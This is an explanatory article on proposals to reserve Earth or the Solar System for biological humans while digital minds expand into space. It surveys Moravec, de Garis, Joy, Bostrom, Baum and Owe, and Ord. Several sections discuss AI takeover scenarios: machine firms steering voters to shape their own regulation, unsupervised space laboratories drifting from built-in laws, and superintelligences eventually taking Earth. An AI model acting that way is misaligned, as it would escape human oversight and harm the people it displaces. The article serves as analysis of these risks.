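# Proposals to Reserve Earth for Biological Humans While Digital Minds Expand into Space

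## What is a reserve for biological humans, and why would anyone propose one?

A reserve for biological humans is a region, usually Earth or the Solar System, that people would keep for themselves while digital minds took the rest of space. The idea comes from writing about the long-term future of artificial intelligence. Its proponents expect machines to eventually outthink people and perhaps outnumber them, and they want to let the machines grow without ending the human species. The main proposals are in roboticist Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), and an online essay called *Sanctuary for Humans*.

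A biological human is a person living in an evolved human body, without radical enhancement or transfer to a computer. Vaccines and pacemakers do not disqualify anyone. Each proposal has to specify how much more modification a person could have and still count.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. Engineers might build one from scratch or make an upload by copying the structure of a particular person's brain. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, applied it to computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, and limited its questions to those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. Whether a machine can feel matters a great deal to the morality of a reserve, but less to the practical problem, since a machine that feels nothing can still compete for land.

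A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An aligned AI is one whose goals match what its makers, or humanity, intend. An AI could be either without being the other, and much of the disagreement about reserves arises because writers expect different combinations.

### Why digital minds might prefer space

Most of the energy is in space. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), an account of Google's research into orbiting data centres, puts the Sun's output at more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. Earth receives about one part in two billion of that light. A solar panel in the right orbit can also be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground, partly because it generates power almost continuously. Capturing a large share of the Sun's output would require a Dyson swarm, a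 very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, because a planet's surface is too small to hold enough of them.

Space also has far more raw material than Earth. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Mass would be valuable for building computers because a computer's theoretical maximum speed rises with the energy it contains, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass. Nobody knows how to mine a star, but asteroids are a more modest start. Moravec imagined landing a small "seed" colony of robots on one, where it would use local matter and sunlight to grow into a facility of almost any size.

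People could in principle use these resources too, but with much more difficulty. Moravec observed that sunlit vacuum suits electronics and optics but is lethal to the wet chemistry of living things. In an essay for HuffPost, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that nowhere else in the Solar System is even as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest. Housing a large biological population beyond Earth would probably require remaking whole planets, whereas computers need no stable habitat of that sort. *digital minds are most of what matters* uses this contrast to argue that most future minds will be digital. The contrast also means that a reserve on Earth would set aside the place people most need, which is a small part of what machines could use.

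Another reason is waste heat. All energy use eventually produces it, and it warms a planet's surface until the planet radiates it away. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, compared with 2.7 from human greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). That is negligible today, but with growth of 1% a year it would double every 70 years, and in a little under 900 years it would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat. Because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, that temperature would rise by about 19%, taking Earth's average from roughly 15°C to nearly 70°C.

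Balbi and Lingam use a simple model of this kind to conclude that steady growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Unbroken growth for that long is a strong assumption, and a society whose energy use levelled off could avoid this result. Solar panels on the ground would also add less heat than nuclear or fossil power, because Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. The limit applies only to a fixed surface area, so a civilisation that generates its power and sheds its heat across structures in space can exceed it, at least for a time.

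Machines are harder to cool in space than its reputation suggests, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and they can only radiate it. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reports that the data-centre satellites SpaceX plans will pump liquid coolant through radiator panels, and Beals lists heat management among the significant engineering problems that remain. The attraction of space is that it has room for enormous radiators with no biosphere underneath them.

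All these reasons apply to an industry that already works in space. But digital minds would start on Earth, where the chip factories, power stations and engineers are, and any competition with people would start there too.

### Why humans might want separation

People could lose that competition without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humanity might lose influence through ordinary economic and political change, describes a scenario in which AI systems find more profitable uses for land, energy and raw materials, and prices rise. Eventually many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy produces more than ever. Because serving machines is more profitable, firms may also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Ordinary property law would not prevent any of this, because every sale could be voluntary.

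Copying speeds the process up, because a digital mind's makers can duplicate it as fast as they can build or buy hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. If copying continues until a digital mind's wage barely covers the cost of running it, wages in general fall towards that cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. People who owned shares or land could live on the income instead, for as long as the law allowed them to keep it.

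Biological humans might also lose control of the law. If a democracy gave every digital mind a vote, anyone who could copy digital minds could create new voters, and biological humans might become a small minority between one election and the next. A democracy that denied digital minds the vote would have to govern a growing population of very capable beings who had no say in its laws.

Even good intentions could lead to displacement. Digital minds might be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Someone who cared equally about everyone's welfare might then want them to have Earth as well as space.

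A border is a single, crude remedy for all of these worries. It takes the land and energy inside it off the common market and keeps digital voters out of human elections. It also settles the human share in advance, so nobody has to defend it each time someone finds a better use for the land. The idea appeals mainly to people who expect digital minds or would welcome them. People who hope to prevent superintelligence altogether have less need of a reserve.

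*Sanctuary for Humans* gives a different reason, based on how people make decisions. If humans manage to build safe AI, they will probably choose what happens to the rest of the universe. The best choice might be a universe of digital people, or of something stranger, but living humans have a strong incentive to talk themselves out of that conclusion if it threatens them. The essay compares this to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head. A firm promise of sanctuary for everyone now alive would remove the threat, and would require setting aside one planet or one planetary system. The argument is good, but it works only if people believe the promise. Someone who expects it to be broken in a century has as much reason as before to vote against the machines.

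### The four choices

Anyone who proposes a reserve has to decide where its border runs, what terms apply to the people inside, who or what guarantees the arrangement, and what may happen outside.

The border could follow the top of the atmosphere, or it could enclose the Moon, the Solar System or the whole galaxy. The terms cover who may live inside, how far residents may enhance themselves, what income they receive, whether someone who leaves can come back, and which machines are allowed. Banning all AI would deprive residents of the medicine and industry it makes possible, but if AI is allowed freely, digital minds may develop inside the border and recreate the original problem.

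The rules outside the reserve can range from complete freedom for the digital minds to a single purpose that humans set for them in advance. How strict these rules need to be depends on where the reserve ends. A reserve that ends at the atmosphere needs strict rules outside it, because it would do little good if someone were allowed to build a Dyson swarm that blocks Earth's sunlight. A reserve the size of the Solar System includes the Sun, so the rules outside it can be looser.

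The guarantor is whoever or whatever enforces the border and the terms, and two of the main proposals hardly deal with it. Baum and Owe list three variables, which are the boundary, what to do with the cosmos beyond it, and what to do on Earth, but they include none for enforcement. This may be because they begin with a thought experiment about a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow, which could presumably also keep a border. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests walling off Earth or the Solar System forever but does not explain who would maintain the wall. This gap is serious because those outside would be far more capable than those inside, and the arrangement would have to last longer than any human institution has.

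### Agreement, gift and neglect

Suppose that in some future century people live on Earth and digital minds live everywhere else. That could happen in at least three ways, which might look the same to people on Earth for a long time.

A reserve might result from an agreement between humans and digital minds. Each side would need to have something the other wants, or at least some way to penalize a breach. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues for coexistence under what it calls a synthetic social contract, in which humans contribute their biological history, their social complexity and a working infrastructure of power stations and chip production, all of which digital agents need. The paper adds that an AI that started a war would risk its own survival. It does not propose a border, but any negotiated reserve would need this kind of bargaining power. The infrastructure is humans' strongest bargaining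 asset at present, but also the one most likely to lose its value, since machines that can make their own chips and power would no longer need people to supply them.

The reserve might instead be a gift from AIs that care about humans, even slightly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to people coming across an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They probably wouldn't want it to die out if sparing it took almost no resources and posed no risk. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave AIs with about that much concern for humanity. Humans would then need no bargaining power, but the AIs would set the terms, and their concern would have to last. According to the essay, that depends on the AIs being competent and coordinated enough to stop their own values, and those of their distant descendants, from drifting.

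The remaining possibility is neglect, in which the machines are indifferent to people and settle elsewhere because it suits them better. The chemist Ugo Bardi expects something close to this. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, he says that humans and AIs compete for land now, but that AIs will find much better energy in space and may leave most of Earth to humans. He compares the eventual boundary to a treeline, which separates forest from grass without anyone enforcing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the inference in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that the Solar System's size gives an indifferent superintelligence no reason to give up even Earth's tiny share of the sunlight.

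The difference would show when Earth became useful to the machines. To take land reserved by agreement, they would have to break a promise and lose whatever humans still provided. To take land reserved as a gift, they would have to stop caring, or come to care more about something else. Neglected land is not really a reserve, because nothing would stop the machines from taking it.

Real proposals often mix agreement and gift. For example, people might agree among themselves to build a reserve into the goals of the first superintelligence while they still control it. Once they could no longer overrule it, the reserve would depend on the AI continuing to want what they had asked for.

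Plans to protect Earth's nature by moving industry into space differ from proposals for a human reserve, though they divide activity between Earth and space in a similar way. Google's orbital project aims to limit the burden of computing on Earth's resources, Beals writes, and two prototype satellites are due to launch by early 2027. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites as an orbital data centre. Szondy (2026) writes in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the scheme would avoid the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. In both cases people own and direct the machines, no one is excluded from any place, and the companies remain free to build on the ground.

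SpaceX's satellites would also fly only 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, inside any reserve that includes the space just around Earth. Gough reports that the European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, objects that the satellites would alter the night sky for everyone on the planet. If a human reserve ended at the atmosphere, its rules would not cover the satellites.

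## How were the first detailed plans meant to work?

Moravec arrived at the idea of a reserve by thinking about unemployment. He worked at Carnegie Mellon University and had spent most of the 1970s trying to get one machine to cross a room. He told Charles Platt, who profiled him for Wired in *Superhumanism* (1995), that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He wanted to know how people would live once nobody needed to hire them. He introduced the border around Earth later in his argument, when he considered what would happen if some people chose to become robots.

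### A pension from birth

Moravec's argument in *The Age of Robots* begins with automation stopping the circulation of money. When machines take factory jobs, people move into services and depend on customers who still earn wages in farming and manufacturing. Once robots do that work too, those customers lose their wages, and robots do not spend money on entertainment. The money collects with the owners of the robot firms. In what Moravec calls the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can pay for. He doubted that a democratic majority would accept this, and expected it to vote itself an income from taxes on the robot firms.

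Moravec thought the United States could do this through Social Security, its state pension. An ageing population would force the government to top up the pension fund from general taxes anyway. It could then keep topping up the fund by taxing robot companies, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

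Moravec argued in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that poorer countries could join in. A fully automated factory needs no trained workers, so a country without them could still attract one and tax it. But a community that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away. Moravec therefore wanted "a little bit of human collusion", with international bodies such as the World Bank protecting countries that could not negotiate good terms alone.

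In the resulting economy, companies pay taxes that fund people's pensions, and people spend their pensions on the companies' products, which gives the companies money for the next round of taxes. People contribute only their choices as customers. Those choices keep companies attentive to them as long as the companies need money. A company that could collect its own energy and raw materials would not need money, so the plan requires something stronger than the market to control it.

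### Law inside the machines

Only humans would vote in Moravec's plan. He saw no reason to extend the vote to robots, and thought voting was one of the very few advantages people would have left. He had few qualms about denying rights to machines far cleverer than their owners. He wrote that keeping a human in slavery takes constant force, but that an engineer could build a robot to enjoy its role. The voters' main job would be to protect their pensions from companies that grew more capable every year.

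Moravec's chief safeguard was to write the law into the machines' motives. He expected the mind of a robot company to have two parts. A very powerful part would reason, simulate and plan. A much simpler part, containing the law, would determine what the company wanted by scoring possible outcomes as good or bad. He compared this to the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. But his version would be far longer, perhaps the whole of corporate law, with human rights, competition rules and weightings to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might still find creative interpretations of the law, so he allowed for a period of tuning.

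Moravec expected that some company would still go wrong, through accident or malice, so he added "police" clauses. These would make lawful companies want to suppress an outlaw, either by refusing to deal with it or by force. Competition rules would make any company that grew too large split into rivals. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, since a human troublemaker is not very dangerous without superhuman equipment. He suggested that legislators might eventually extend the police clauses to defend the whole planet.

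Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first, and that the system looked fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. Everything would depend on how people wrote the laws, and he thought the best minds of the twenty-first century would devote themselves to writing them.

The police clauses are better than Platt's objection suggests. They can work even if some companies break the law, as long as the lawful ones are stronger together than the outlaws. But they would fail if all the companies shared a fault, such as the same drafting error in their motives, because no lawful majority would be left to enforce the law. The scheme also assumes that a machine's goals sit in a separate part, simple enough for legislators to edit. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that acquire their goals in training, and they have no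 such part.

Later writers discuss at length whether law can protect people from much cleverer beings, but Moravec himself described one way it could fail. He wrote that companies, to win customers, would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who write the companies' laws and set their taxes, so companies could use the same methods to influence how they are regulated, though Moravec did not draw this conclusion.

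### The exit clause

Laws built into companies would not bind people, and Moravec expected it to become possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain with a superior artificial substitute. A person converted this way could become as dangerous as an outlaw company, without ever having had built-in laws. If governments banned the conversion, some people would do it in secret, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found them. If governments allowed it, converted humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

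Moravec's compromise would let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds", but require anyone who wanted more to leave. Emigrants would give up their legal standing as human beings, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and absolute freedom there, with neither help nor interference from Earth. Moravec even wondered whether voters might let a person both stay and go, with one copy, altered to prefer staying, remaining on Earth while a bolder copy left.

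This clause makes Earth a reserve. Without it, the plan would be a very generous welfare state. The clause is humane as borders go, because it gives dissatisfied residents somewhere to go and the money to get there. Its weakness is that Earth would be paying people considered too dangerous to stay, and they would keep growing nearby, in the same solar system.

### The Exes

Moravec called the emigrants "Exes" because they were ex-humans, and he used the same word for ex-companies. Companies would go into space because taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth would be high, but they would need massive research projects to keep up with their rivals. A company would put its laboratories on asteroids and have them send new designs home. While the parent company traded on Earth, the laboratories would share its concerns and laws. If the parent went bankrupt, nobody would supervise them any more.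 Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

He expected the Exes to develop faster than Earth, partly because they could build on any scale, redesign themselves whenever they liked and trade inventions with one another, while the companies on Earth had to pay taxes, obey competition law and tailor their products to human tastes. Competition in space would also be harsher. If an Ex failed to keep up, a neighbour would probably absorb it and use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for other goals.

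The inbuilt laws would fade in space. An ex-company would rarely deal with the people and taxes those laws concern, and it would keep rewriting itself with no human voters to direct the changes. An ex-human would start with no mandatory laws. Moravec still had some reasons to expect Exes to behave decently. They could remember billions of acquaintances, so cheats would struggle to find partners, and an immortal Ex would keep its reputation for as long as it lived. Each Ex might also keep a constitution of basic principles that it rarely changed, even as it redesigned the rest of itself.

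These reasons apply more to how Exes would treat each other than to how they would treat Earth. A reputation for honesty is useful with partners who have something to trade, and people on Earth would have less and less that an Ex wanted. Moravec also left the final choice among constitutions to natural selection, since they would vary slightly and the more effective ones would spread. That process would not favour Exes that spared Earth when they could use it.

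Moravec thought people who left Earth late would be in particular trouble, because established Exes might routinely eat them. He compared these latecomers to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under hungry birds. A few might escape beyond the Solar System. Others might negotiate favourable terms before they left and let an Ex absorb them.

So the exit clause becomes less useful with time. The first people to leave would find space largely unoccupied, but their great-grandchildren, with the same legal right, would arrive among far more powerful minds that could prey on them. Anyone who thought they might ever want to leave would have a reason to go at once, even if they would rather spend another fifty years on Earth.

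### Was the reserve ever meant to be permanent?

*The Age of Robots* could suggest that people who stayed on Earth would be safe. In the essay, the latecomers get into trouble by leaving, and space is so big that superintelligence could grow for a very long time before noticeably affecting the galaxy. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) repeated the plan almost word for word, including the police clauses and the exit clause.

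He was blunter with Platt. The machines in space, he said, would soon use up the matter and sunlight around them. They would then compete by thinking instead of expanding, and turn themselves into ever denser computers. The result would be a sphere of cyberspace inside a shell of robots, spreading towards Earth. Because these machines would be far ahead of the ones on Earth, they would eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless". He gave his projection at least a 50% chance of coming true.

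This did not make him gloomy, because he expected the machines to be interested in where they came from. They would be able to re-create human civilisation in simulation, down to the last atom, and would probably do so many times. Blair printed an extract from a book Moravec was writing, to be called *The Age of Mind*. In it, the expanding cyberspace records the old universe as it consumes it, and spreads as fast as any warning could travel. It absorbs early Exes in outbound starships, who may live on as simulations without noticing. Even emigrants who left early enough to escape would only delay losing their independence.

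Moravec's *Robot*, published around the start of 1999, kept the main parts of the plan. Wired's review, *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (1998), said the book expanded and substantiated the vision from Platt's profile in the magazine. Robot companies still support humanity in retirement, laws still require them to be "nice", and some people still become ex-humans. Some details are less flattering to people. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), humans own the companies only nominally and may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

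In a passage of the book quoted by the computer scientist Bill Joy in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Moravec describes how placental mammals from North America eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the two continents. He argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, by outbidding them. Under his plan, taxation would prevent this and could support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

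The reserve was therefore never meant to be permanent. Moravec called it a retirement and expected it to end eventually. He did not consider this a failure. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and no more its extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. For his purposes, the taxes and police clauses had to work only long enough for people to live well and leave if they wished. They would not ensure that biological humans survived indefinitely, and Moravec's own writing explains well why not.

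### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who built artificial brains, expected a similar separation and thought it would come with a war. He made this forecast in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, and hoped it would prove wrong.

De Garis calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he compared how fast such a machine might process information with the speed of a human brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of up to 10¹⁶ bits a second. He estimated that an artilect the size of an asteroid, storing one bit on every atom, could process 10⁵² bits a second, or 10³⁶ times as many. This measures speed, and de Garis accepted that builders would also have to learn from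 neuroscience how a brain turns its signals into intelligence. But if artilects were even remotely that far beyond people, nobody could predict how they would behave.

Cosmists, in de Garis's terminology, are people who want to build artilects anyway. They believe, with near-religious conviction, that humanity's destiny is to create a higher form of being, and that the survival of one species on one small planet matters little by comparison. Terrans want to stop them, though a Terran need not believe that artilects would be hostile. People swat mosquitoes without much thought, and nobody could be certain that an artilect would treat people any better, so the only way to avoid all risk is never to build one. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding hardware to their own brains. De Garis described himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran.

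In de Garis's scenario, accidents with clever machines lead governments to ban further progress, and the Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them then leave Earth, perhaps posing as an asteroid mining company, and found a secret colony called Cosmosia, where they work on both artilects and weapons. This leaves ordinary humans on Earth and the builders of digital minds in space, much as Moravec's exit clause would. Hal Finney compared the two forecasts in a post to an online mailing list, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). He wrote that Moravec expected temporary stability while the machines in space matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them.

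De Garis is pessimistic partly because the Cosmists could not get far enough away. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, too far for any spacecraft he expected this century. The colony would have to settle in the asteroid belt, near the outer planets or in the cloud of comets beyond them. Missiles from Earth could still reach it there, though it would have plenty of warning, and its own weapons could reach Earth.

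Greater distance would not satisfy the Terrans, because they object to artilects existing at all, and an artilect that left could come back. De Garis allowed that Terran politicians might hope artilects would go off "in search of bigger things" and ignore humans. He thought the politicians would still have to prepare for the worst, by which he meant exterminating the Cosmists.

The problem is worse because Terrans would have to attack before an artilect existed. They might win a war against other humans, but they would have no chance against a finished artilect. Cosmists could foresee this and would arm themselves in advance. Each side would then have grounds to fear the other even if neither had attacked.

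Emigration might be impossible. Moravec assumed that voters would pay people to leave and turn into something else, but de Garis thought that Terrans might scan the brains of people leaving Earth, turn back any Cyborgs they found and possibly kill them on the spot. A Cyborg's implant might take up only a few cubic millimetres, but Terrans would already see its owner as an artilect in human disguise. This is a serious problem for the exit clause, which depends on voters being willing to pay the people they fear most to leave.

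De Garis's evidence on the scale of the war is weak because he extrapolated from only three earlier wars. He took the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), continued the curve, and arrived at billions for a war late in this century. He also reported that his lecture audiences split about evenly when he asked them to vote on building artilects. But people who go to lectures on artilects are an unusual sample, and he expected most of the public to side with the Terrans in the end.

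His argument about timing assumes only that a powerful group will regard any artilect, anywhere, as an intolerable risk and will have time to act. It does not depend on those figures. He wrote that if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to runaway self-improvement in less than about five years, people would probably not have time to go to war with each other over it, though they might still end up at war with the machines. If the change took longer, he had looked for a realistic way to avoid the conflict between people and had not found one. A reserve could reassure the Terrans only if its guarantor could stop an artilect from returning, and no human army could do that.

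### Joy's reply

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He read *Robot* soon after it appeared, and concluded that people should not build such machines at all. One reason was that he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with less success than he wanted, and he thought that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. This doubt applies to Moravec's plan because the companies' inbuilt laws are software that has to keep working in machines cleverer than the people who wrote it.

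Joy also rejected space as an escape. Some people were suggesting that humanity should protect itself from dangerous technology by spreading across the galaxy as quickly as possible. Joy asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, who would be most of the human race, and whether the problems might follow the emigrants anyway. He was thinking of people fleeing a dangerous Earth, while Moravec wanted to keep Earth safe by sending the danger into space. The objection that the problems might follow applies to both plans, since neither has a way to keep the danger away from the people it is meant to protect.

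Joy also rejected the consolation that Moravec offered. A person transferred into a machine would probably not be human in any sense we understand, Joy wrote, and the robots "would in no sense be our children". If he was right, a machine takeover of Earth would be the end of humanity, even if the machines remembered humanity faithfully.

Joy's alternative was relinquishment, meaning people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. He admitted that robotics would be harder to police because its uses are mostly commercial. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

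Moravec answered Joy at a symposium called *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He put the possibility of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" because they need no special materials, people can develop them on a small scale, and every small improvement lets one company grow at the expense of another. Joy had cited the same ease of access as a reason for alarm, and they may both have been right. Moravec thought that society would develop defences, as living things evolved immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, for example, a thousand times as many people would work against it as had created it.

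That answer is reasonable for a disease made by a few people in a laboratory, because the defenders have nearly all the resources. It does not apply to the Exes. Moravec himself expected them to grow faster than Earth, so the defenders would eventually be weaker.

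## How large would the reserve be, and where would its border run?

Moravec and de Garis left the machines close enough to Earth to come back. A larger reserve would keep them farther from people. Later proposals range from reserving Earth alone to reserving the whole Milky Way. Proponents argue that space is so vast that even a generous reserve would leave nearly all of it to digital minds. The arithmetic supports this, but it is a poor guide to how much digital minds would give up in the first few centuries, when they and people would have to agree on a reserve.

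### From one planet to a galaxy

Bostrom suggests the largest reserve. In *Superintelligence* he considers an AI told to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure minus suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do this inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom prefers to let the AI convert almost everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way".

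He imagined people and other animals flourishing in his preserve for billions of years, with the opportunity to become blissful posthumans, so it would not be strictly for biological humans. A galaxy has room for all of them, but anyone who wanted to remain a biological human would have far more capable neighbours and might want a second, smaller reserve within the first.

*Sanctuary for Humans* would accept either the Solar System or Earth as the reserve. Baum and Owe start with Earth and some of the space around it, but think the reserve could grow to include the Solar System or even the Milky Way.

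Other writing defines a reserve by what it excludes. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is addressed to anyone who lets an AI improve itself or create its own successors. It asks them to preserve people's option to live without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a person can. One planet might be enough if AIs elsewhere could not interfere with it. Bardi expects machines to leave people most of Earth, and the physicist Max Tegmark has described dividing Earth into zones.

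### The Earth-Cosmos Binary and its variants

Baum and Owe's September 2022 preprint contains the most detailed design. Humans and all other life on Earth would continue more or less as they are, while beyond the border an advanced AI or comparable technology would carry out radical optimization, perhaps by rearranging a planet into a giant mind. People would have to choose in advance what it should optimize, such as happiness alone or a mixture of happiness and biodiversity. Baum and Owe leave open that choice, the position of the border, and the rules on Earth, so the Binary covers many possible plans. They offer it mainly as a compromise between people who want to preserve humanity and people who would replace humanity with something better.

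*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) traces the idea of a reserve in academic work to the "planetary parks" that Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed for Mars in 2004. Settlers would use the rest of the planet but leave the parks in their original state. Visitors would travel on fixed routes or land at fixed sites, sterilize the outside of their suits and vehicles, and leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind. No uncrewed spacecraft could land. Elvis and Milligan question that last rule, because a robot would surely pollute a park less than a crew would. The rule makes more sense for a human reserve, which would be meant to admit people and keep machines out.

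In one of several variants of the Binary that Baum and Owe describe, the AI discovers better methods of optimization as it spreads outward. Rebuilding the regions it had already optimized would mean replacing whatever lived there, just as optimizing Earth would mean replacing humans. Baum and Owe suggest leaving those regions alone and using the new methods only farther out. They call the result an Earth-Cosmos Ternary because it has three concentric zones, and the process could repeat indefinitely.

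Sparing the older zones would give up little space, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A zone reaching halfway to the final edge would contain only an eighth of the total volume. But Earth's nearest neighbours would always be products of the earliest and crudest methods, which is a drawback if those methods were also the least safe.

If people never agree on what to optimize, they could divide the cosmos into slices that fan out from Earth, not necessarily equal in size, and let each faction optimize one by its own values. Baum and Owe call this a "pienary". A faction could do things in its slice that nearly everyone else abhorred. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans*, discussing a similar plan to give each person a share of the universe, imagined someone using theirs to torture copies of a political figure. The slices would also all meet at the Solar System, so dividing distant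 galaxies would not settle who got to use Mercury.

In the last main variant, digital minds would leave a preserve around any other inhabited world as well as Earth. Baum and Owe call this Indigenous Cosmic Cheese because the resulting map would be full of holes. If the inhabitants of another world had better values than ours, digital minds could adopt those values in the region they optimize. Baum and Owe also mention the possibility that Earth is already inside such a preserve, designed to hide everything outside it from us.

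These extra preserves would work only if digital minds could recognise life before they started rearranging a planet. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, notes that astrobiologists have imagined life on Saturn's moon Titan that uses liquid methane instead of water. This possibility makes it hard to judge how much harm a spacecraft from Earth could do even on Titan, which is close by astronomical standards.

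### How much each reserve would take

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the affectable universe as everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. Its edge is currently about 16.5 billion light years away, because the accelerating expansion of space puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The region that spacecraft could reach must be somewhat smaller, because they travel slower than light.

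Ord also estimates the power of the starlight available to civilisations of different sizes. His figures make it possible to put the reserves on one scale:

| Reserve | Starlight available | Share of the affectable universe's starlight |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1 part in 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Solar System | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 part in 10²⁰ |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 1 part in 1 billion |

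The Milky Way is one of 20 billion galaxies, but on these figures it is about 20 times as bright as the average, so its share of the light would be larger than one in 20 billion.

Some proposals overestimate how much there is to share. Bostrom wrote that a Milky Way reserve would still leave a hundred billion galaxies, five times as many as Ord thinks we could affect. *Sanctuary for Humans* supposes that there could be a septillion (10²⁴) star systems, which is at least ten times too many. Neither mistake weakens the argument much, because the reserves would still be a tiny share of the total.

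The speed of spacecraft matters more. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of the speed of light, but only 116 million if launched at half the speed of light. Ord notes that anything slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light may be unable to leave the Milky Way. If nobody ever built a craft fast enough to travel between galaxies, Bostrom's "small preserve" would leave digital minds with nothing.

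Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to judging the Milky Way reserve by its share of all galaxies. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he argues that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the decision because the same things will happen there either way. Reserving the Milky Way might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be an enormous sacrifice however many other galaxies there are. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the reserve.

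### The cost in the first centuries

Shares of the affectable universe also don't account for travel time. Ord calculates that reaching half of the galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, a spacecraft would need more than 40 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and only about a dozen stars would be within its range in a century. A reserve the size of the Solar System would therefore include nearly everything within reach when the two sides made their agreement, even though it would take only one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight in the long run.

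The Solar System is also the obvious place to launch from. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to throw material from the planet into orbit around the Sun and turn it into more solar collectors, which would then power faster mining. On their assumptions, this feedback would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and produce a Dyson swarm. The swarm could then take at most six hours to launch probes to every galaxy within their range, if each probe delivered only a 30-gram self-copying machine. With a 500-tonne machine, the heaviest Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years.

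*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) is more cautious about the probes. It estimates that they would weigh around 50 tonnes, and suggests sending 100 or even 1,000 to each galaxy because most might not survive the journey. Launching them could take thousands of years and might require a magnetic accelerator hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The essay still predicts that the first wave would leave from the Solar System, since the power and industry would be there. A reserve covering the whole Solar System would rule out both plans.

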